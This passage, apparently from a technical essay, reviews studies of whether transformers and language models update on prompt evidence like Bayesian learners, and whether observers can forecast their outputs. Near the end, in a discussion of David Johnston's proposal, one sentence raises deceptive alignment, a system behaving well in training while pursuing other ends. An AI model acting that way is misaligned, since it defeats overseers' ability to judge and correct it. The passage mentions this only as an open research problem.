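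The draws closely followed the uniform prior for the empty prompt and Beta(6, 28) for the prompt with 5 ones. Aswadi and colleagues show this by plotting the histograms over the exact curves, but they give no numerical distance between the two. The method uses the network's outputs but not its weights or activations, so here it checks a forecast the observer had already made from the training process.

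Earlier studies compared only predictions, but Aswadi and colleagues warn that different posteriors can give the same average prediction. A learner certain that the bias is 3/17 also gives the next flip probability 0.176, but it will still predict 0.176 after another 1, while the Bayesian predicts 0.2. Aswadi and colleagues' own example is a regression with two unknown coefficients and a single observation. Under one prior, the posterior has a single peak. Under another prior, which expects some coefficients to be close to zero, most of the posterior probability is on one coefficient or the other explaining the observation. For one new input, the first posterior predicts values around zero and the second predicts either a positive or a negative value, yet both predictions average zero.

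They also trained transformers on three harder kinds of task. In *balls and urns*, the network receives balls drawn from an urn that holds 12 types in unknown proportions. In *linear regression*, it receives inputs and noisy outputs related by eight unknown coefficients. In a *Markov chain*, the sequence moves among ten states, with unknown probabilities that depend on the current state. Each network's training data came from a short list of tasks, and the table compares the network's recovered posterior with the exact posterior for that list.

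| Tasks | Network's parameters | Tasks in training | Prompt from a training task | Prompt from a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | 118,000 | 8 | match | match |
| Linear regression | 3.5 million | 8 | close match | no match |
| Markov chains | 100,000 | 4 | looser match | looser match |

Aswadi and colleagues point out that the network for the Markov chains was about the same size as the urn network but had to track 90 unknown numbers instead of 11. Their exact posterior also left out the small amount of evidence provided by the choice of the first state.

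After a prompt from a new regression task, the network's draws matched neither the posterior for the eight training tasks nor the one for the full range of possible tasks. The reason is unknown. The network may have beliefs that differ from both, or its probabilities may not satisfy the conditions under which the draws represent a posterior. Nobody has a practical test to distinguish these explanations. In either case, an observer could not have used either posterior to predict what the network generates after such a prompt.

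### Few training tasks and many

An observer who knows the training tasks still has to choose between two priors. Suppose the training sequences came from two coins, with biases 0.1 and 0.9. The *memorising* predictor uses only those two coins as its prior. The *generalising* predictor uses the uniform distribution from which the two biases were drawn. After 17 ones in 32 flips, the memorising predictor favours the 0.9 coin by 81 to 1 and gives a probability of 0.89 that the next flip is a 1. The generalising predictor gives 18/34, or 0.53.

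The two priors are orthogonal, but the next-flip forecasts still converge if the flips come from one of the two training coins. They never converge on a coin with bias 0.55, because the memorising predictor's forecast tends to 0.9.

The memorising predictor achieves the lowest possible log loss on the network's training data. In 2022 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that language models learn from prompts by implicit Bayesian inference over tasks from their training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using regression problems with eight coefficients and varying the number of tasks.

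With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the memorising predictor. With more, it moved towards the generalising one and solved new problems much better than the memorising predictor. More examples of each task brought the network closer to the memorising predictor until the number of tasks passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, after which they brought it closer to the generalising one. An observer who computed the exact optimum for the training distribution would therefore have forecast the network less accurately than one who ignored the list of tasks and used the smooth distribution the tasks were drawn from.

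The threshold depended on the network and the training procedure as well as the data. It was higher for networks with more layers or wider internal representations, and lower under stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. A smaller transformer switched at about 2,900 tasks. So if two networks trained on the same 10,000 tasks, one could be above its threshold and the other below.

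Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift in the recovered posteriors for all three kinds of task. With urns and prompts of 16 balls, they detected the shift by comparing posteriors but not by comparing predictions.

### Networks that generalise first and memorise later

A network can also change from one predictor to the other during training. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found that for some numbers of tasks a transformer first fitted the full distribution of tasks and later drifted towards the ones in its training set, which they called "forgetting". Its lowest error on new tasks matched the generalising predictor's, but by the end of training its error had risen to between those of the two predictors. Aswadi and colleagues saw the same reversal with 32 regression tasks, 32 urns and 8 Markov chains.

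*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) builds on these observations to forecast the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. If the memorising predictor had weight 0.3 in the coin example, the forecast after 17 ones in 32 flips would be 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.7 × 0.53, or about 0.64. The weights come from a trade-off between how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is.

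The generalising predictor is simpler because it doesn't have to store a list of tasks, so it has more weight early in training. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, and this advantage accumulates with each training step until it outweighs the penalty for storing the list. Each extra task lengthens the list and also shrinks the advantage, because a long list of tasks resembles the distribution they came from. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and their experiments showed this trend.

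The formula has three free parameters. Once fitted to some of the trained networks' outputs, it predicted next-token probabilities almost perfectly in urn, regression and classification problems, across training stages and numbers of tasks, including conditions left out of the fit. An observer doesn't need access to the weights to use it, but one who had only the training data would first have to train some similar networks and record their outputs to fit the parameters.

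An observer sometimes needs to compare a network with more than two predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a transformer trained on Markov chains with four. Two of them memorise and two generalise. In each pair, one predictor uses only how often each state occurs, and the other uses which state follows which. After the record 0101010101, a generalising predictor that only counts states gives the next 0 probability 1/2. One that counts transitions, starting from a uniform prior, gives it 5/6. The network moved through these strategies in distinct stages, and its loss levelled off near that of one predictor before it moved on to another. A forecast for one stage could therefore be badly wrong for the next, even though the process generating the data never changed.

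### Forecasting how a network will depart from its data

In the cases so far, the observer could name an ideal predictor that the network resembled. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a network's departure from the ideal. The paper mainly studies *diffusion models*, which generate a whole sequence at once by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps.

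One of their processes is the tent map. Each sequence has 64 values, starts at 0.25, and uses a single number r drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Each value x is followed by r times the smaller of x and 1 − x. Nishi and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 such sequences without giving it r, then had it generate 10,000 sequences and found the r that best fit each one. As in predictive Monte Carlo with an empty prompt, the distribution of these r values shows the prior over r that the network has in effect learned.

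That distribution should have been uniform, but the network produced too many sequences with r between about 1.1 and 1.4 and too few with r above 1.5. The total variation distance from uniform was 0.186, compared with 0.004 for the training data. Individual sequences could still look plausible.

To predict this shift, they introduced a *data deviation kernel*, a rule that imitates the small mistakes diffusion models are known to make. It replaces short pieces of a training sequence with similar pieces from other training sequences and adds random noise where needed. Recomputing r for the altered sequences shows which values become more common and which become less common. For example, suppose r had only two values, equally common, and small mistakes made 20 percent of the high-r sequences look low-r but only 5 percent of the low-r sequences look high-r. The low value's share would rise from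 0.5 to 0.575.

The main version of the forecast uses the network's outputs but not its weights or activations. Nishi and colleagues matched the size of the artificial mistakes to the errors in the sequences the network generated, including how those errors varied with r. A second version, which uses nothing from the trained network, gradually increases the size of the mistakes and stops where the predicted shift first settles into a stable shape.

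For the tent map, the version matched to the network's errors came within 0.019 of the network's actual distribution, and the version without any outputs came within 0.037. The uniform distribution was off by 0.186. Random noise of the right size alone came within 0.046, so much of this accuracy doesn't depend on the details of the kernel.

The results were less consistent across three training runs of each model. The matched forecast missed the tent-map networks by 0.036 to 0.084. For the logistic map, another simple rule that can produce chaotic sequences, two of the three networks had shifted by 0.155 and 0.133, and the forecast missed them by 0.108 and 0.102. The forecast did no better than assuming no shift on simple sine waves, where the networks hardly shifted. It removed well over half of the error for a simulated double pendulum and for most runs in which a model planned paths through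 a maze.

None of these forecasts covers transformers. Nishi and colleagues trained a transformer on the tent map, and its distribution shifted by 0.368, about twice as much as the diffusion model's. They made no prediction for it because the kernel describes mistakes typical of diffusion models, and they had no equivalent for transformers.

### What the observer needed besides the data

Even with a complete list of training sequences, the observer could not have known which prior to use. The sequences are compatible both with a prior limited to the tasks in the list and with the smooth distribution those tasks were drawn from. Which one describes the network depends on its size, the training procedure and how long training lasted. The observer needed to know the distribution of tasks, the limits of the architecture and the stage of training.

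The two most successful forecasts of imperfect networks relied on outputs for some of this information. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three parameters to trained networks, and Nishi and colleagues measured the size of their network's errors. The second version of the tent-map forecast shows that an observer can sometimes make a forecast without outputs, with about twice the error, but only if she already knows what kind of mistakes the architecture makes.

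For a language model, the distribution of tasks is the hardest of the three to supply. Nobody drew the books and newspapers in talkie's corpus from a prior that an observer could write down. Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether predictive Monte Carlo also works for large language models, whose forecasts have failed tests of the martingale property, which an exact Bayesian's forecasts would satisfy.

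## A language model given evidence in its prompt

Nobody chooses a prior for a large language model before training it. To forecast the model's probability of heads on the next flip after giving it the results of fifty coin flips, an observer has to find out how it responds to evidence in a prompt. If it behaves as though it had a prior over the coin's bias and conditioned that prior on the flips, her own Beta prior will soon give nearly the same probability. Otherwise, the merging theorems give her no reason to expect that agreement.

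*Everything Is Prediction* points out that a model with fixed weights is a single distribution over whole texts. It therefore always conditions on the words of its prompt. But a distribution over strings of heads and tails can obey every law of probability and still make heads more likely on every seventh flip, or give recent flips more weight than early ones. To match a Bayesian who believes in one coin with a fixed bias, the distribution must also give the same probability to all sequences with the same numbers of heads and tails, whatever their order.

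### The martingale property with a coin

Suppose a learner has a Beta(3, 2) prior, as if it had already seen three heads and two tails. Its probability of heads on the next flip is 3/5, or 0.6. If the flip lands heads, the next forecast is 4/6, and if it lands tails, 3/6. The learner expects heads with probability 0.6, so the average of its two possible forecasts is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

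The forecast will move whichever way the coin lands, but the average movement is zero. This is the martingale property.

Suppose a language model also starts at 0.6 but moves to 0.7 after heads and stays at 0.6 after tails. Its average next forecast is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.66. Because the model is a single distribution over texts, 0.66 is also the probability it gives, before either flip, to heads on the second one. A person could consistently hold these probabilities if they expected someone to swap the coin between flips, but not if they thought both flips came from the same coin, since heads would then be equally likely on each. A failure of the martingale property therefore shows that the model does not treat the flips as interchangeable.

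Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the other 50, one at a time. The order of the patients means nothing. But if the property fails, the model's predictions shift, on average, after it reads data it has generated, so its prediction for a given patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last. Falck and colleagues call this shift an "introspective hallucination".

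Falck and colleagues tested models ranging from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the coin test, each model saw 50 flips of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, then generated many continuations of either 25 or 100 flips. They compared the flips early in a continuation with the later ones. To see how much difference to expect by chance, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 11) hardly changed the expected range, so a model whose results fell outside it was unlikely to be a Bayesian predictor with some other ordinary prior.

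Most models stayed within the range over 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they left it more often over 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on measurements from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a third test, which used sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from prompts is not Bayesian.

The researchers acknowledge that long continuations are a harsh test. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each flip, perhaps by starting to write some other kind of text, it will do so at least once in 22 percent of 25-flip continuations and 63 percent of 100-flip continuations. The shorter test is more relevant to an observer who wants only the model's next forecast.

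Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, goes further and argues that a model with fixed weights cannot update a belief when it receives a new prompt. That doesn't follow, because the small transformers trained on known random processes also had fixed weights when researchers tested them, and their outputs still followed the correct posterior closely in several tasks. Madden also says that models with more instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow users' requests) generally did worse in Falck and colleagues' tests. This was true of the coin tests, but GPT-3.5, which had such tuning, did best on the bell curve test.

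### Forecasts from flips that someone else supplies

An observer can also write the flips into the prompt and compare the model's next forecast with a Bayesian's. The model then never reads its own output, so its mistakes cannot accumulate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) got more favourable results in such a setting in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Their models often began with a biased prior for the coin but then broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their errors came from the prior rather than the updating. Flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias.

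A learner's prior can make its forecast look rash even when it updates correctly. After one coin flip lands heads, a learner with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads. A learner with a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, which favours strongly biased coins, gives a probability of 0.92. After 75 heads in 100 flips, both give about 0.75.

*BayesBench* (2026) found errors that such a prior may not explain. It showed models 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, from coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compared their forecasts with those of a reference that started from a uniform prior. The models usually moved in the right direction, and larger ones separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger models' forecasts frequently moved towards 0 or 1 when the reference was far from both.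 A prior can cause such extreme forecasts only early in the sequence, so if they persist late in the sequence, the model is updating too strongly.

The order of the evidence may also affect a model's forecast. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) illustrates one way this could happen, using *positional encodings*, which mark where each token stands in a prompt. Suppose a network summarises a series of coin flips by averaging the encodings at the positions of the heads. Two prompts with the same number of heads in different places then produce different summaries, and may produce different forecasts. This example is simplified and doesn't describe any real model. But if order has this kind of effect, an observer can't predict a model's forecast from the number of heads and tails alone.

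### Bayes' theorem in ordinary sentences

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models update on sentences, which are more typical of the evidence in prompts than coin flips are. In one prompt, a conversation about literature, the speaker's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers".

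By Bayes' theorem, the evidence should multiply the odds of Austen against Shakespeare by its likelihood ratio. Imran and colleagues took every quantity from the model. They measured the likelihoods with text that named the author before giving the evidence, and the updated odds with text that gave the evidence first. These are different strings, and the way a language model computes probabilities doesn't force the resulting numbers to satisfy the theorem. The model's probabilities for the speaker's taste can therefore violate Bayes' theorem even though its probabilities for texts form a single consistent distribution.

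The test used 6,460 cases in ten categories, each combining two candidates with a piece of evidence and a conversation. Imran and colleagues calculated the correlation between the change in log-odds that each model should have made, given its own likelihoods, and the change it did make. The correlation rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Across all the models, it increased with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906).

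A model that always moved half as far as Bayes' theorem requires would still have a correlation of 1, because correlation measures only whether large changes occur where they should. The slope relating actual to required changes was below 1 for every model, and between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten that Imran and colleagues list in detail. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that favours Austen four to one would raise a model's probability for Austen from 0.5 to about 0.66 instead of 0.8. Even the best of the ten moved in the direction its own likelihoods implied only 76 percent of the time.

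Imran and colleagues don't know why the models updated too little. They suspect a connection with the evidence sentences, to which the models assigned much lower probabilities than to the authors' names. Random errors in the required changes could also account for part of the shallow slope. The models were not instruction-tuned, so the result may not hold for the assistants most people use. An earlier study by Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Imran and colleagues suggest that its measure, based on the size of errors, may have penalised the more confident model.

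### Beliefs that drift while a model writes

Modern systems often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the prompt for the text that follows. An observer who forecasts the answer must allow for changes of belief that no outside evidence causes. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether such changes are predictable. They recorded the probability a model expressed before and after reasoning, then fitted a straight line to the change against the starting probability. The slope of this line is the *Martingale Score*. If it is 0.1, the change will on average be 0.04 higher for a model that starts at 0.9 than for one that starts at 0.5. For a Bayesian the slope would be zero, because its present belief would already include any change it could predict.

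The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Each model was tested with no special instructions, with a request to think critically, and with a request to stick to its initial view. When a model reasoned by itself, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three exceptions were all for paper reviews in which the model was asked to stick to its initial view. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can accumulate.

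When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, the pattern disappeared. Twelve of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions.

The probabilities in this experiment are GPT-4o's judgments of how confident each piece of reasoning was, not values taken directly from the models' outputs. Its judgments correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, who checked about 20 problems each. Random errors by the judge would tend to make the score negative, so they can't account for the positive results. But the judge could have produced positive results by mistaking longer arguments for more confident ones.

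Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used multiple-choice questions so that they could read the probability of each answer from the output without a judge. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question repeatedly, with each model's previous answers in the prompt. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so on average its probabilities shouldn't change. But they changed over roughly the first five answers, then settled.

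Two remedies reduced the drift, and they worked best together. In one, Kim and colleagues asked the question several times in separate conversations and put those answers into the prompt at the start. In the other, they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones.

Kim and colleagues treat the distribution a model settles on as its true belief, but their accuracy figures make this hard to accept without the remedies. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama answered 78 percent correctly when asked directly, but its settled distribution favoured the correct answer only 50 percent of the time. Putting five separate answers into the prompt raised this to 78 percent. The fine-tuned model's probabilities also matched its actual success rate better in most comparisons. However, with one separate answer in the prompt, it was worse calibrated on a set of science questions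 than the original model was when asked directly, so self-consistency does not guarantee good calibration.

### Where the tests disagree

The four studies look at different kinds of new text, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict between them.

| Study | New text in the prompt | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | data the model generated | Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 | coins: mostly passed over 25 flips, failed more often over 100 |
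| Imran and colleagues | a sentence of evidence | up to 14.8 billion parameters, no instruction tuning | changes too small, more consistent in larger models |
| He and colleagues | the model's own reasoning | six chat models, including GPT-4o | moved towards its starting view in 51 of 54 set-ups |
| Kim and colleagues | the model's earlier answers | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B | drifted for about five answers, then settled |

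Falck and colleagues found that drift got worse over time, while Kim and colleagues found that it stopped. But Falck and colleagues first gave their models 50 real coin flips, which may have had the same steadying effect as the separate answers in Kim and colleagues' prompts. Their models also failed most often over 100 flips, whereas Kim and colleagues measured drift mainly over the next ten answers. Both results fit a model that is unsteady at first, then consistent for a while, then unreliable in very long continuations. Nobody has checked this by running both tests on the same model.

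Studies disagree about whether models update too little or too much, partly because they use different standards of comparison. Imran and colleagues compared each model with its own likelihoods, while *BayesBench* used an outside reference with a uniform prior, so a model may pass one test and fail the other. The tasks also differ in how clear the evidence is. A model has to infer what a preference for social observers suggests about Austen, whereas the evidential value of a coin flip is plain.

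An observer can expect a larger model to update its beliefs in the direction its own likelihoods imply more often than a smaller one does, but she can't expect it to update by the right amount. Results from He and colleagues suggest she should adjust her forecast towards the model's first impression if it reasons before answering. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and it is unclear how far their figures apply to the stronger systems of late 2026.

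### Forecasting from the number of examples

An observer can still predict the beliefs of a model that isn't exactly Bayesian if its departures follow a rule. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose such a rule for prompts that contain many examples of the same behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were something it would say. Before each statement, the prompt contained up to 128 similar questions with the answers that a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would give. As the number of examples grew, the model's probability of answering in character stayed low at first, rose steeply and then levelled off.

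Their rule treats this probability as a belief that the persona is the right one to imitate. After N examples, the logarithm of its odds is

b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount. For a Bayesian who regarded the examples as independent and equally informative, α would be zero and each example would add the same amount. With α between 0 and 1, each one adds less than the last.

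With made-up values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are √N − 6. The probability of answering in character is then about 0.02 after 4 examples, 0.12 after 16, 0.5 after 36 and 0.88 after 64. A Bayesian with the same b and γ but no discount would reach 0.5 after 6 examples, so an observer who ignored the discount would expect the behaviour to change far too early.

This forecast uses only the prompt and three numbers fitted to the model's earlier outputs. Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by *activation steering*, adding a chosen direction to its internal activations while it runs. Steering with strength m adds a term, a × m, to the log odds, as a change of prior would. In the example above, a steering term of 2 would lower the halfway point from 36 examples to 16.

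The formula's best result came from the combined version, whose predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's probabilities, averaged over the five personas, on cases left out of the fit. Bigelow and colleagues chose those cases by leaving out particular steering strengths. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill in the effect of an untried steering strength, but not that someone who had watched the model with 16 examples could have forecast its behaviour with 64. An outside observer can't apply steering, and if the company that runs the model applies it without telling her, her fitted value of b will be wrong.

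Bigelow and colleagues fitted their curves to averages over many prompts, so the response to a single prompt may differ from the curve. They also chose behaviours the model could learn completely within 128 examples. They got similar results when Llama had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news, which suggests the rule isn't limited to personas.

### Training a model to update like a Bayesian

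Developers can also train a model to update its beliefs as the theorems assume. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes work at Google in which a model recommends flights to a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and is then told which one the traveller preferred. The traveller's tastes stay the same, so each choice is evidence about the next.

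The Bayesian solution assigns a probability to every combination of tastes and updates it after each choice. Suppose flight A scores 0.8 for price and 0.2 for duration, and flight B scores 0.3 and 0.9, where higher scores mean a higher price or a longer journey. A traveller who dislikes expense twice as much as long journeys prefers B, while one with the reverse weighting prefers A. Choosing B therefore raises the probability that the traveller is the first kind, and the program uses the new probabilities to pick its next recommendation.

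This *Bayesian Assistant* was right 81 percent of the time by the final round. Language models without special training did much worse, and many stopped improving after the first round. Human participants improved more than most of the models but were still less accurate than the Bayesian Assistant.

The researchers then fine-tuned models in two ways. *Oracle teaching* used conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. *Bayesian teaching* used the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. Including the mistakes helped because the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations depend only on evidence the model can see. An oracle that recommends the right flight in the first round uses information that isn't in the conversation, and a model can't learn to infer tastes from that. Models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations made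 the same choice as it did about 80 percent of the time. They also did better at recommending hotels and products from online shops, although they were trained only on flights.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) later examined how closely these models' behaviour follows the Bayesian solution. A version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned with Bayesian teaching matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a version fine-tuned with oracle teaching. The original Gemma was close to the one-third expected from guessing. Reordering the first four rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model, as would be expected of a Bayesian.

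When the model trained with Bayesian teaching disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the Assistant's second choice and 17 percent to the Assistant's last. It disagreed more often when the Assistant was uncertain. Its probabilities were also more extreme than the Assistant's, so an observer who used the Assistant's probabilities to predict the model's would have underestimated the model's confidence.

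All these comparisons use only the prompt and the output. Elsewhere in the paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues read estimates of the traveller's tastes from the models' activations and moved them from one model into the other, which improved the oracle-taught model's recommendations. An outside observer can't do this, but she doesn't need to if she knows how the developers trained the model. She can run the Bayesian solution on the same five rounds and expect to predict the recommendation about five times in six, although the same calculation would have been almost useless for the original Gemma.

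### Two models and an endless text

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires absolute continuity as well as good updating. For language models with fixed weights, we can use elementary probability to work out whether this condition holds, without running an experiment. The argument here is therefore a derivation, not a result from the studies above.

A language model's last step is the *softmax* function, which converts the score z of each token in the vocabulary into a probability by computing eᶻ and dividing by the sum of eᶻ over all tokens. Since eᶻ is positive for every finite score, every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a text is a product of these token probabilities, so every finite text also has positive probability, even a million repetitions of one word. Any two models with the same vocabulary therefore assign positive probability to the same finite texts.

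The result is different when both models run forever. Suppose each model, P and Q, predicts the next token from only the last L tokens, which makes it a *Markov chain of order L*. Suppose also that after some passage c of length L, P and Q give different probabilities to some token t, say 0.70 and 0.71.

Suppose P generates an endless text. Only finitely many passages have length L, so there is a smallest probability that P ever gives to a token. Whatever came before, the chance that the next L tokens spell out c is at least this probability to the power L. This bound may be tiny, but it is the same throughout the text, so c appears infinitely often with probability one. After each appearance, the next token is t with probability 0.70, so by the law of large numbers the share of appearances followed by t tends to 0.70. If Q generates the text, the share tends to 0.71.

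The event "the share tends to 0.70" therefore has probability 1 under P and probability 0 under Q. The two models are orthogonal, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1 after every prompt. Kakutani's criterion doesn't apply, because the tokens aren't independent, but a difference of 0.01 after only one possible passage is still enough to make the models orthogonal.

With full memory, the gap between the sceptic's and the optimist's next-flip forecasts vanishes as flips accumulate. If each could use only the last 100 flips, the gap would stay at 7/109, or about 0.064, forever. They would still learn about a new coin quickly, but would forget old evidence as fast as they gained new evidence. A language model with a limited context window can likewise learn a good deal from its prompt, but it never gets the unlimited evidence the theorem assumes.

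The argument requires that the weights stay fixed and that the models share a vocabulary and differ after at least one full window. Nothing outside the window, such as a file of notes, may carry information forward. The probabilities must also be the exact softmax values. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and computers round very small numbers to zero. Either can make some finite texts impossible for one model but not for another. Some systems stop when the window is full, and the theorem does not apply to them because they produce no endless text.

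Orthogonality over an endless text matters little for forecasting a short answer. If two models' next-token probabilities never differ by more than 0.001 in total variation, their forecasts of a 20-token answer differ by at most 0.02. The bound rises to 0.63 over 1,000 tokens and approaches 1 as the text grows. To predict a single "yes" or "no", the observer needs a second model, or a formula, that gives nearly the same probabilities as the first for one token after one prompt.

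## The same text corpus learned from different starting points

An observer who needs a second model to forecast the first could train another network on the same text. She might also use her own judgment in place of that network, since she too learned to write by reading. David Johnston proposed on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, that people and pretrained models might come to share opinions because they learn from overlapping text. If so, she could use her own probabilities to forecast the model's.

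### A reader and a model with overlapping libraries

Johnston argued in *When can a mimic surprise you?* that anyone who can forecast the training data of a "mimic", his term for a generative system, can also forecast its behaviour. His later proposal concerns people who misjudge what a system will do for them. For example, someone might ask an AI system to make them rich and imagine what being rich is usually like. A better forecaster would consider how this particular system might make them rich, which could leave them worse off.

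The same mistake can happen with text. Suppose a person misjudges 1 percent of true texts and 1 percent of false ones. If half the texts they normally read are true, then 99 percent of the texts that seem true to them are true. But suppose a generator produces 100 true texts and 9,900 false ones. The person accepts 99 of the true texts and 99 of the false ones, so half the texts they keep are false. Their error rates haven't changed, but their judgment is reliable only when the generator's distribution over texts resembles that of the texts they normally read.

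Nobody knows how to build a generator with a particular person's distribution, but Johnston hopes that learning could produce one. A child starts with very broad guesses about which strings of words might mean something and refines them by listening and reading. A transformer starts with broad guesses fixed by its initial weights and refines them during pretraining. Johnston's condition for agreement is that these two sets of starting guesses, or priors, are "mutually dominated". In the merging theorem's terms, each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. The child and the transformer can then start with very different probabilities and still come to agree, as long as they see enough of the same data.

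Johnston does not claim that this condition holds. He considers three possibilities: almost any brain-inspired architecture might be close enough, a rough copy of the brain might be needed, or the copy might have to be more accurate than present science can make it. He rejects the first because the models of the time had not come to match people: they predicted the next word much better than people do, but wrote long, correct texts less well than skilled writers.

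The shared evidence is also more limited than the theorem requires. Reading talkie's 260 billion tokens at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take a person more than a thousand years. People also learn from conversation and experience, which no text corpus fully records.

### Agreement about simple features

As a fallback, Johnston suggests aiming for agreement about a few features of a text instead of its exact words. Two useful features are whether a text seems true to the person and whether it is true. These sort all texts into four kinds, and with only four kinds, a prior over their frequencies can easily allow for every possibility. If the person starts with a uniform prior, then checks 80 texts that seemed true and finds that 76 were, the probability that the next such text is true is (76 + 1)/(80 + 2), or about 0.94.

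As with the coin of bias 0.65, this smooth prior merges only weakly with the generator's output, but that is enough for judging the next text. The person's prior can also cover the generator's possible frequencies even if the generator has a far broader range of texts. However, the generator's possible frequencies may not cover all those the person considers possible, for example if the generator could never write reliably true text.

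Johnston points out that anyone with enough texts labelled true or false could estimate these frequencies by ordinary statistics, without any merging. He thinks a person's untrained sense of a text may still matter where labels are hard to get. For example, someone might tacitly assume that a text won't harm them psychologically, and so never think to penalise harmful texts in training. Learning the frequencies from scratch may take too much data for more complicated features, such as being a clear and correct plan on a given topic. Johnston says a better theory is needed.

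Johnston lists further difficulties. People may not make important decisions in a sufficiently Bayesian way for the theorem to apply, and approximate agreement may not limit how bad a decision can be. It may be impossible to check whether a real system meets the conditions. Once a system acts in the world, a person who learned mainly by watching may misjudge the effects of its interventions. A system might also behave well in training while pursuing other ends, which is known as *deceptive alignment*. Johnston isn't confident that all these problems can be solved, but he thinks the chance of success is comparable to that of other alignment research.

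Nobody has measured the distance between a person's distribution over texts and a model's, but researchers can test a weaker claim that the proposal needs. If learning from the same text makes a person's distribution and a network's closer, it should do the same for two networks with the same architecture that differ only in their random starting points.

### One model trained ten times

By 2020 researchers had reason to doubt that training on the same text from different starting points would give the same result. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), earlier work had found that fine-tuning BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could give substantially different results with different training seeds, and that both the initial weights and the order of the data contributed. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem *underspecification*, meaning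 that many trained models can do equally well on the usual tests and still behave differently elsewhere. The blank days in the weather record posed a similar problem, because two hypotheses fitted every reading equally well.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the team added nine runs to the existing one for each size, making ten. Runs of the same size used the same data, code and settings but different seeds, which determined the initial weights and the shuffling of the documents. The software shuffled the documents before cutting them into sequences of equal length, so the runs used the same documents but not exactly the same sequences.

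*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the ten runs at each size. It compared the models' next-token probabilities at every position in passages of held-out text containing 4,662 tokens.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which appeared earlier as the extra log loss of a wrong forecast. Suppose one network gives "drought" probability 0.9 and "flood" 0.1 as the next word, and a second gives each 0.5. The divergence of the second from the first is

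0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

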